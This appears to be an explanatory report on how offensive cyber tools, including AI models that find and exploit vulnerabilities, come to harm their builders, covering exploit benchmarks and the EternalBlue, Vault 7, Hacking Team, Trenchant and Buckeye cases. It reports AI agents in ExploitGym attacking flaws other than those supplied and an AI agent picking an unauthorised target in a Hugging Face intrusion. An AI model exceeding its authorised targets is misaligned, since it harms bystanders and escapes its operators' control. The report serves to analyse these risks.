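# Blowback risk when states or firms build offensive AI capabilities

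## What offensive capabilities consist of and how they can harm their builders

An offensive cyber capability is the means to break into other people's computers to spy on them, change what the computers do or stop them working. Intelligence agencies and armed forces build such capabilities, private companies sell them, and AI models can now do much of the work. Some of these tools have later harmed their makers or bystanders, which intelligence officers call *blowback*. How blowback happens depends a good deal on what the capability consists of.

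### From a flaw to an operation

The starting point is usually a *vulnerability*: a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its makers did not permit. Imagine a photo viewer that sets aside room for a caption of 100 characters and never checks how long the caption in a file really is. A caption of 5,000 characters spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other things it needs. Most of the time the viewer just crashes. (Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is one of the oldest kinds of flaw.)

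A crash by itself gives an attacker very little. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that turns the vulnerability into access or control. Here it would be a picture whose caption makes the viewer run the sender's commands. Turning a crash into control takes a different and often rarer skill than finding the flaw, because modern systems have defences against it. One defence shuffles the layout of memory each time a program starts, so the attacker cannot tell where anything is.

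To keep access after breaking in, the attacker leaves software called an *implant* on the target, which might copy files, record keystrokes or simply wait. The implant needs *infrastructure*, meaning the servers and internet addresses through which it sends material back and receives orders. *Operators* pick the targets, decide when to move from one machine to the next, and try to avoid notice. A buyer who has only an exploit can get in but can't do much afterwards.

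Exploits also become less effective over time. Suppose a researcher at an intelligence agency finds the photo viewer's flaw in January and the agency keeps it secret. The flaw is a *zero-day*, because the vendor does not know about it and has had zero days to fix it. No patch (a corrected version of the software) exists. In June somebody else reports the flaw and the vendor issues a patch. The flaw is then an *n-day*, publicly known and fixable but still open on every computer whose owner has not installed the patch. The agency's exploit works on fewer machines each month, though it may keep working on neglected ones for years.

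Between January and June the agency practised *retention*, which means keeping a vulnerability secret in order to use it. The alternative was *disclosure*, which means telling the vendor. An agency that retains many flaws or exploits has a *stockpile*. Retention can also put the agency's own country at risk, because its hospitals, ministries and homes very likely use the same photo viewer.

### What AI adds

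*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovering vulnerabilities from developing exploits for them, two skills that people often conflate. AI models now do both. They can also take over part of the operators' job when they work as *agents*, meaning that someone gives them tools and a goal and they choose their own steps.

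Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the model that made governments pay attention. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a general-purpose language model that happens to be "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic kept it off general sale. After the model had found thousands of zero-days, the company launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use it to secure important software. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's last public model before it, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

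Those are a vendor's figures about its own product, and a count of flaws depends heavily on how much anyone spends looking. In May, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provided a controlled comparison using 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. Each task gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which for the photo viewer would be the file with the endless caption. The agent must then run its own commands with privileges it should not have, and prove it by fetching a secret string that only such commands can reach. An AI judge reads the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw described.

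Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then re-ran the solved tasks with the defences on. The results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Solved with the given flaw, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Secret string captured by any flaw, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 | 210 |
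| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |

The best model's score of 157 out of 898 is about 17 per cent. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can yield an exploit, so the model succeeded on roughly a quarter of those. It was also still improving when time ran out. In a separate run with six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 stalled within the first half hour.

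The defences stopped most of the attacks, and so did the companies' own misuse filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The main experiments left the companies' filters off, so the table measures what someone could do with the unfiltered model. That is the relevant figure for a company's own staff, a government customer with special access, or a thief.

In 69 of Mythos Preview's captures and 90 of GPT-5.5's (last column), the agent got in through a flaw other than the one the testers had supplied. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. In a few cases it decided that the supplied flaw was a dead end and searched for new ones. Wang and colleagues reasonably count this as a sign of ability, but it also means that a description of the intended attack was a poor guide to what the agent would attack.

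A second benchmark, ExploitBench, keeps an important defence on. It consists of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, with the protective "sandbox" around the engine's memory in place. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview took full control of the engine on 21 of them. No other model did so even once under the same test software, though one managed two with a private set-up. For one flaw Mythos Preview produced an exploit that worked almost every time, where the public ones had worked by luck. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dropped it as too complicated. (Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves; the benchmark's creators checked the results.)

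Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. Nearly all of those benchmarks test exploitation. The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking code that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

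Epoch AI concluded that the new model's improvement at exploiting flaws was real, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That may matter more than it sounds, since a person has to check every report.

### Newer results

Several models have since passed Mythos Preview. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported an ExploitGym score of 42.4 per cent for the model of that name, against 30.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. These scores may not be comparable with the May figures, because OpenAI ran its two models without a time limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 per cent in the original paper, but OpenAI later reported 25.95 per cent for it, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to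 Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. If GPT-6 Astra ran under similar conditions, about two-fifths of the apparent climb from 13 to 42 per cent comes from how the test was run rather than from a better model. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because neither had a time limit.

OpenAI also placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of its own risk framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a human directing each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for security risks, describes trials on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found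 and exploited several zero-days but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the hardest grade.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole cyber operations by having them attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended firm. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By 1 December the institute had a much harder network with no deliberately built-in way to break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every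 time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on a simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to hack. Human operators used to be the part of an offensive capability that nobody could copy onto a disk, but software now does much of their work, at least in a simulation.

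### Who builds these capabilities, and why

Intelligence agencies build offensive cyber tools to read other governments' secrets and sometimes to sabotage equipment remotely. Contractors do much of the work, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Spyware firms sell finished products to police forces and security services that could not make their own. The best known of these firms is probably NSO Group, founded in Israel, whose Pegasus software takes over mobile phones.

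AI companies measure their models' hacking ability partly to decide what they can safely release, and they now also sell it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the company's most capable cybersecurity model to vetted organisations, starting at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that intervene on dangerous tasks. For buyers, the safeguards and vetting therefore separate an offensive capability from an office assistant.

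The intended customers are defenders, but an intelligence agency both defends and attacks. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was using Mythos Preview. This was odd because the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, though other organisations with access mostly used it to scan their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

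According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the *Financial Times* reported in June that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations, that the model could help it break into networks in China or Iran, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to adapt the model. It is unclear whether those engineers take part in live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a weaker version of the same report, in which the NSA has only begun to explore offensive uses after trying the model on its own systems and then on Microsoft's. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the newspaper's sources were "people familiar with the arrangement". Two news organisations therefore have unnamed sources for the NSA's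 use of Mythos, but only the *Financial Times* has them for its offensive purpose.

The NSA, one of the most capable state actors, seems to have gone to a commercial supplier. If the reports are right, this upsets an earlier expectation. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, and that everyone else would use off-the-shelf ones.

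### Blowback and its routes

The word "blowback" is older than computer hacking. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped to overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran. In an internal history written the following year and quoted by The Intercept, the CIA told officers who work on such operations never to forget the "possibilities of blowback" for their own country. The *New York Times* published the history in 2000, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), an article on the coup.

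The political scientist Chalmers Johnson did most to spread the term. In a 2001 essay that Targ (2013), in *The CIA’s Iranian Coup and 60 Years of ‘Blowback’*, quotes, Johnson traced it to the CIA document and called it a metaphor for unintended consequences. (Oddly, Johnson's own book *Blowback*, from 2000, never mentions the coup, as Norouzi (2010), in *Chalmers Johnson Talks “Blowback”*, points out.)

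For cyber capabilities, blowback means harm from the capability itself to its builder, the builder's citizens or allies, or bystanders. This is narrower than "unintended consequences", which covers almost anything that goes wrong after a secret operation. Blowback can occur in four ways.

Offensive tools can harm their builder if an outsider copies them from the builder's computers or an employee sells them. Because the builder still has its own copy, it may not notice for a long time. An AI model can be stolen or sold in the same way, because a copy of its *weights*, the numbers set during training, is enough to run it.

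Tools can also leak through ordinary use. An exploit has to reach its target to work, so the target, or a security firm watching the target's network, may end up with a copy. In the example, the victim has the booby-trapped picture. A skilled analyst can work out which flaw it uses and send a similar picture to someone else.

An offensive capability can act beyond its target without anyone stealing or analysing it. An implant that spreads by itself can reach computers its makers did not intend to reach, and an AI agent can pick a target its makers did not authorise, as happened in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The captures in ExploitGym that used flaws other than those supplied are a mild laboratory version of the same tendency.

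In *rediscovery*, unlike the other cases, nothing leaves the builder's hands. A second party independently finds a vulnerability that the builder already holds and uses it against the builder's own citizens. The builder knew of the flaw and chose not to have it patched, and the capability depended on that choice. The harm therefore counts as blowback as long as disclosure would have prevented it, even though the second party would have found the flaw anyway.

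Retaliation differs from blowback, which is harm that comes from the builder's own capability. If a government discovers that a rival has infiltrated its ministries and responds with sanctions, arrests or an attack of its own, the rival suffers for the intrusion, and would have suffered much the same had it bribed a clerk instead of using an exploit. A useful test is whether the harm would still have occurred if the rival had used a different tool. Some cases are both retaliation and blowback. A victim may strike back with a copy of the tool that hit it, in which case the motive is revenge but the damage comes from the builder's own capability.

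## Theft, leaks and insider sales of hacking tools

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing and auctioning hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Nine months later criminals were using one of them, code-named EternalBlue, to lock computers around the world, including those of hospitals and offices with no connection to the agency.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) traces the flaw to a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake as the photo viewer's unchecked caption. Windows often had file sharing on by default, so an attacker could move from one computer to the next without anybody opening a file.

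The NSA reportedly used the tool for five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, quotes a former official who called the intelligence gathered with the tool "unreal". An unnamed former employee had worried that a target might discover the exploit and turn it against the United States, leaving the entire Department of Defense vulnerable. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), which draws on the same investigation. The agency did not tell Microsoft until it learned that someone had stolen the tool.

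It is still unclear how the thief got the NSA's tools. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, gives two possible explanations: someone broke into a server the NSA used to launch attacks, or an NSA employee left the tools exposed on a remote computer. News reports date the theft to 2013. Keller (2019), in *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities*, links the leak to Harold Martin, a former contractor who pleaded guilty in 2019 to taking classified documents and devices home for more than 20 years. But his plea does not show that he gave files to the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has publicly established who the group's members are.

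The rest of the sequence is much firmer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012 | The NSA starts using EternalBlue, if the reported five years is right |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools |
| By early 2017 | The NSA privately warns Microsoft about the flaw |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, tells English hospitals to install it |
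| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 21 April | Check Point's sensors record the first large wave of attacks |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide |

Users had 59 days between the patch and WannaCry, and the exploit was not public for the first 31. Microsoft rated the update critical, but the NSA officials who had warned the company did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

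The damage began before WannaCry. The April release also contained DoublePulsar, an implant for Windows machines. Check Point Research counted more than 400,000 infected computers in about 150 countries before 12 May, and could not tell whether one group was responsible or many. (Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and this is its own figure.)

WannaCry was self-spreading ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. Counts of its victims vary. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017), a Reuters report, gives at least 150 countries, and SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* gives more than 300,000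 computers. The counts would probably have been higher if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the evening of the attack. The malware tried to contact a particular web domain, and it stopped locking computers once the switch was activated.

The attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not a specific target. It locked 34 of the trusts out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but still faced disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals diverted ambulances.

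The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and, assuming the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments, estimated a total of about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but the National Audit Office found that nobody had collected data on how many patients emergency departments turned away.

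Costs are harder to establish. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, but when the auditors reported in October 2017, the NHS had not totalled its spending on overtime, IT consultants and restoring systems. A *New York Times* story that Keller quotes put the worldwide damage from EternalBlue at "billions of dollars", which covers every attack using the tool up to 2019, not just WannaCry.

In June 2017 a destructive worm called NotPetya spread using EternalBlue, as WannaCry had. A month earlier Derek Manky, a strategist at the security firm Fortinet, had told Reuters that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come from the published toolkit. De Tomas Colatin writes that someone also adapted a leaked NSA exploit for Cisco's network equipment to work on newer versions of the software than the NSA had written it for.

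The agency's staff also suffered. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers publicly identified Jake Williams, a security trainer who had written about them on his company's blog, as a former member of the NSA's hacking group. He had never disclosed that job, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

### The CIA's Vault 7 files

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had files, which it called Vault 7, from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that builds hacking tools. The CIA's internal review, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), described the leak as the largest data loss in the agency's history.

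Joshua Schulte, a CIA officer, abused his administrator privileges and secretly sent the files out in 2016, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). The agency did not notice until WikiLeaks published them a year later, because the system that held them "lacked user activity monitoring and a robust server audit capability", according to the review quoted by TechTarget.

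Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020) reports that reviewers could not determine how much data the CIA had lost. Their estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, a nearly 190-fold difference, which suggests that the agency kept poor track of its data.

The reviewers blamed the unit for putting weapons-building ahead of its own security, which had become "woefully lax", a phrase Raphael Satter of Reuters quotes from the review. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so someone with access to one could reach the others. Users shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives. The unit had also failed to prepare "mitigation packages", plans for limiting the damage if the tools became public, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified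 report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*.

If someone had stolen the tools for a hostile state and not published them, the CIA might still not know about the theft, the reviewers wrote. The agency might also not know if someone had stolen the vast majority of the data on its mission systems, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

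People disagree about how much harm Vault 7 did. At Schulte's trial a former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor", and prosecutors spoke of exceptionally grave harm to national security. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leaks largely inconsequential, since most of the files were instruction manuals for old tools. These views can partly be reconciled, because exposure can ruin a spy agency's tools and reveal its past operations without giving criminals much to use. WikiLeaks' first release contained names and brief descriptions of tools, whereas the Shadow Brokers published working exploits.

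Schulte's 40-year sentence is a poor measure of the damage because it also covers child pornography offences, contempt of court and lying to the FBI (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*).

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an unknown hacker announced on Twitter that they had broken into the company's network, and posted its internal files and messages. The leak contained hundreds of gigabytes of data, including exploits for Windows and for Adobe Flash Player, a browser add-on that was then very common, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days*.

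Criminals began using the first leaked Flash exploit almost immediately. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), an analysis from the security firm F-Secure, shows Flash attacks rising from 6 July, the day after the leak. Criminals added the exploit to six exploit kits, which are packages they install on a website to try a range of exploits on each visitor. Before Adobe released a patch on 8 July, SecurityWeek reported that at least one kit was already using the flaw to install the ransomware Cryptowall.

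The security firm Malwarebytes, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hacking Team exploits in the wild*, called this one of the fastest documented cases of its kind and suggested it happened because Hacking Team had left detailed instructions. Good documentation helps thieves as much as paying customers.

A few days later, researchers found a second unpatched Flash flaw in the same files, so users who had promptly installed Adobe's update were exposed again. Criminals were interested in the two Flash exploits, and *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) traces how several independent espionage groups also took them up.

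### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Peter Williams sold his employer's tools rather than giving them away as Schulte did. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant. Trenchant is a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the American government and a few allies.

A general manager at a U.S. defense contractor stole at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which openly advertises for exploits and whose customers include the Russian government.

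Court documents show unusually clearly how the trade works. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes a first contract in April 2022 for about $240,000, one in December 2023 that promised $2 million, and one in June 2025 that promised $500,000. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support, at $10,000 a month, to keep the code working as vendors changed their software.

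The contracts promised about $4 million in total, of which Williams received $1.3 million. Prosecutors say Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. This keeps out foreign hackers, but Williams worked inside the building and carried the code out on a portable hard drive. The company learned of a leak only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first contract, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its tools. It opened an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. According to Zero Day, the company fired one of his subordinates, and Williams kept silent while others blamed the man for the thefts. Williams kept selling tools until the summer of 2025, even while meeting FBI agents about the case, and confessed in August.

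In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department puts the contractor's loss at $35 million, but that figure comes from Williams' own estimate for two of the eight tools. Prosecutors asked for the full $35 million in restitution. In May the court ordered $10 million, on top of $1.3 million it had already imposed. The company's evidence about its losses is under seal, so outsiders cannot check the $35 million figure or the $10 million award.

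The victims are also hard to identify. Prosecutors named none, but wrote in the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* that the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". The US Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams recognised code he had sold in use by a South Korean broker, and then made at least one more sale. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, that the broker that bought them also had private customers, and that Williams had picked the tools least likely to cause harm.

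Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that changed hands repeatedly during 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not determine how the kit had passed between them.

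Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that L3Harris probably built the kit. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two anonymous former employees had told TechCrunch, Franceschi-Bicchierai's outlet, that Trenchant developed at least part of it. The post also relays speculation that the kit leaked through Williams' sales. The timing fits, but nobody has publicly matched the kit to the eight components he sold.

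### What the losses have in common

| Owner | What it lost | Who took it | How long before the owner knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Exploits for Windows, Cisco routers and Linux mail servers | Unknown | Up to three years, if the theft dates from 2013 |
| CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of files | An employee | About a year |
| Hacking Team | Hundreds of gigabytes, including unpatched exploits | An outside hacker | Unknown; the hacker announced it |
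| Trenchant | At least eight exploit components | A senior manager | Two and a half years |

The CIA, the NSA, Hacking Team and Trenchant all kept many tools where one person could reach them. This makes it easier for developers to reuse each other's code, but the owner can lose years of work through a single lapse. The first three each lost a large collection at once. At Trenchant, Williams had access to all of the company's products but sold the tools one at a time.

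Insiders were responsible for the thefts at the CIA and Trenchant, and possibly at the NSA. Insurance Journal (2025) also cites a 2018 case in which a former employee of the spyware firm NSO Group allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it. Insiders are hard to stop because they need access to do their jobs. At Trenchant, the insider had more access than anyone else and was also investigating the leak.

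The owner of a stolen tool still has a copy, so it usually learns of the theft from what the thief does next. Publishing the tool reveals the loss immediately, but a thief who sells it has a strong reason to keep quiet, because an exploit loses most of its value once the vendor patches the flaw. A spy service that steals tools for its own use has the same incentive. Publicly known cases therefore probably over-represent thefts followed by publication, and the true number of losses is likely to be higher. Some Chinese hackers, for example, were using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them.

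### The leak or the missing patches?

Microsoft had patched the flaw two months before WannaCry. Fortune reported at the time that many security experts therefore blamed the Shadow Brokers and users who had not installed the patch more than the NSA. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed the government for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

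The British evidence gives the experts considerable support. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. NHS Digital had sent two alerts, but no one checked whether trusts had acted on them. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began, only 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched trusts. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, as calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and preventable with basic precautions.

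Some victims, however, had no patch to install. About 5 per cent of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and the company did not issue a patch for it until after the attack. Some of these machines were MRI scanners with XP built in, which hospitals could not update themselves. Hospitals could have disconnected the scanners from the network, but staff would then have had to move results by hand.

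The timing of the attacks suggests that the leak mattered a great deal. Attackers can work out what a patch fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Yet the first large wave of attacks that Check Point reported came 38 days after the patch and only seven days after the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. WannaCry's makers used a modified version of EternalBlue. They might eventually have built their own exploit from the patch, but the leak meant they didn't have to.

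The Hacking Team case separates the harm caused by a leak from the harm caused by slow updating more clearly than WannaCry does. Attacks using the company's first Flash exploit began on 6 July, two days before a patch was available. The harm in those two days came entirely from the company keeping the flaw secret and from the theft of its files. After 8 July, slow updating also contributed, as it did with WannaCry. Slow updating plays a larger part with Coruna, because Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, and the kit does not work on current iPhone software.

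Most of WannaCry's damage required both the leak and slow patching, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the damage to each. Such an attack probably would not have happened in May 2017 without the leak, and the leaked exploit could have infected almost no computers if everyone had installed the patch.

The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret was a third cause, which people arguing about patching tend to overlook. If the agency had told Microsoft in about 2012, users would have had five years to install the fix instead of 59 days. Microsoft was still issuing patches for Windows XP then, so the scanners' manufacturers could have had one too. Some machines would still have stayed vulnerable, and the NSA would have given up a source of intelligence that its staff prized. But the agency's late warning left hospitals with a deadline they did not know about, and only the agency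 knew how powerful the exploit was.

### The Baltimore dispute

WannaCry's link to the NSA is solid because many researchers had copies of the malware and could compare its code with the leaked exploit. Other attributions are much weaker. In May 2019, ransomware disabled thousands of Baltimore's city computers for weeks, shutting down email and disrupting house sales and water billing. The *New York Times* reported that EternalBlue was a key component of the malware, which would have meant that an NSA tool had been used against a city a short drive from the agency's headquarters. Keller repeated the claim and treated it as a scandal.

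The newspaper's sources were unnamed "security experts briefed on the case", and the passages Keller quotes contain no technical evidence. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, soon said the NSA had told him there was no evidence that EternalBlue had played a role. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so. Joe Stewart, an independent malware analyst, then examined a sample of the ransomware and found no trace of the exploit in it.

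Stewart's finding is strong evidence against the claim that EternalBlue was part of the malware, but it does not settle whether the attackers used the exploit at all. Intruders often use one tool to move through a network and another to lock the files, so the attackers could have used EternalBlue before deploying ransomware that did not contain it. Only records from the city's own network could show this. Even if the attackers did use the exploit, it may have made no difference, because intruders already inside a network can often spread with stolen passwords instead. By the time of the attack, the exploit had been public for two years and Microsoft's patch had been available for 26 months.

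## Copying tools after they have been used

A rival can copy a tool by recording an attack that uses it, without stealing it from the builder's offices or buying it from a seller like Peter Williams. At least one Chinese espionage group probably obtained NSA exploits this way, and it was using them to attack others months before the Shadow Brokers published anything.

### What a victim can capture

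How much of a tool the victim can copy depends on where the tool runs. In an attack over a network, the program that composes the malicious messages stays on the attacker's computer. The victim can record only the messages, so anyone who wants to repeat the attack has to write a new program to send them. Other tools, such as those that turn an ordinary user's privileges into full control, run on the victim's machine after the break-in. These arrive as files, so the victim can save a copy of the tool itself.

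An analyst with a recording of an attack can work out which parts of the code the attack needs and build a new version around them. Security firms do much the same work to protect their customers. The recording may come from the victim or from a spy service that was already watching the victim's network.

Attackers try to keep their tools from being copied. Websites that deliver spyware often check that a visitor has a real phone of the right model before they send anything, which keeps the exploit away from many analysts. PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor, also encrypted its exploits on the way to the phone, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Encryption offers limited protection because the phone has to decrypt the code to run it.

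### Buckeye

On 31 March 2016 an espionage group that security firms call Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong. Its tool installed a version of DoublePulsar, the implant that the Shadow Brokers released a year later. An hour after the first attack, the group used the tool on an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's 2019 analysis, *Buckeye*, documents these attacks and later ones in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. According to CBS News, none of the known targets was in the United States, so the harm fell on bystanders and on US allies such as Belgium.

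The tool combined two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. EternalRomance, an NSA exploit, also used the first. The second helped the attackers learn the target's memory layout, and Buckeye seems to have found that flaw itself. The NSA's exploits got the same information in other ways.

Symantec thinks Buckeye most likely rebuilt the NSA's tools from recorded network traffic, possibly after watching an NSA attack. Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the version that later leaked. It worked on newer releases of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which the tool's original developers may have written. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the program for managing the NSA's exploits, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools. Buckeye could also have got them from a badly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider, but the technical evidence for either is weaker.

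Symantec does not name countries, but it attributes the tools to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for the NSA's hackers, and it matched them to tools in the Shadow Brokers' release. Other researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. The evidence for Buckeye's involvement is strongest for the first attacks, because a backdoor that Symantec already knew as Buckeye's delivered the tool. Buckeye appeared to stop work in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using the tool until at least September 2018. Either the group continued quietly or it passed the tool to someone else.

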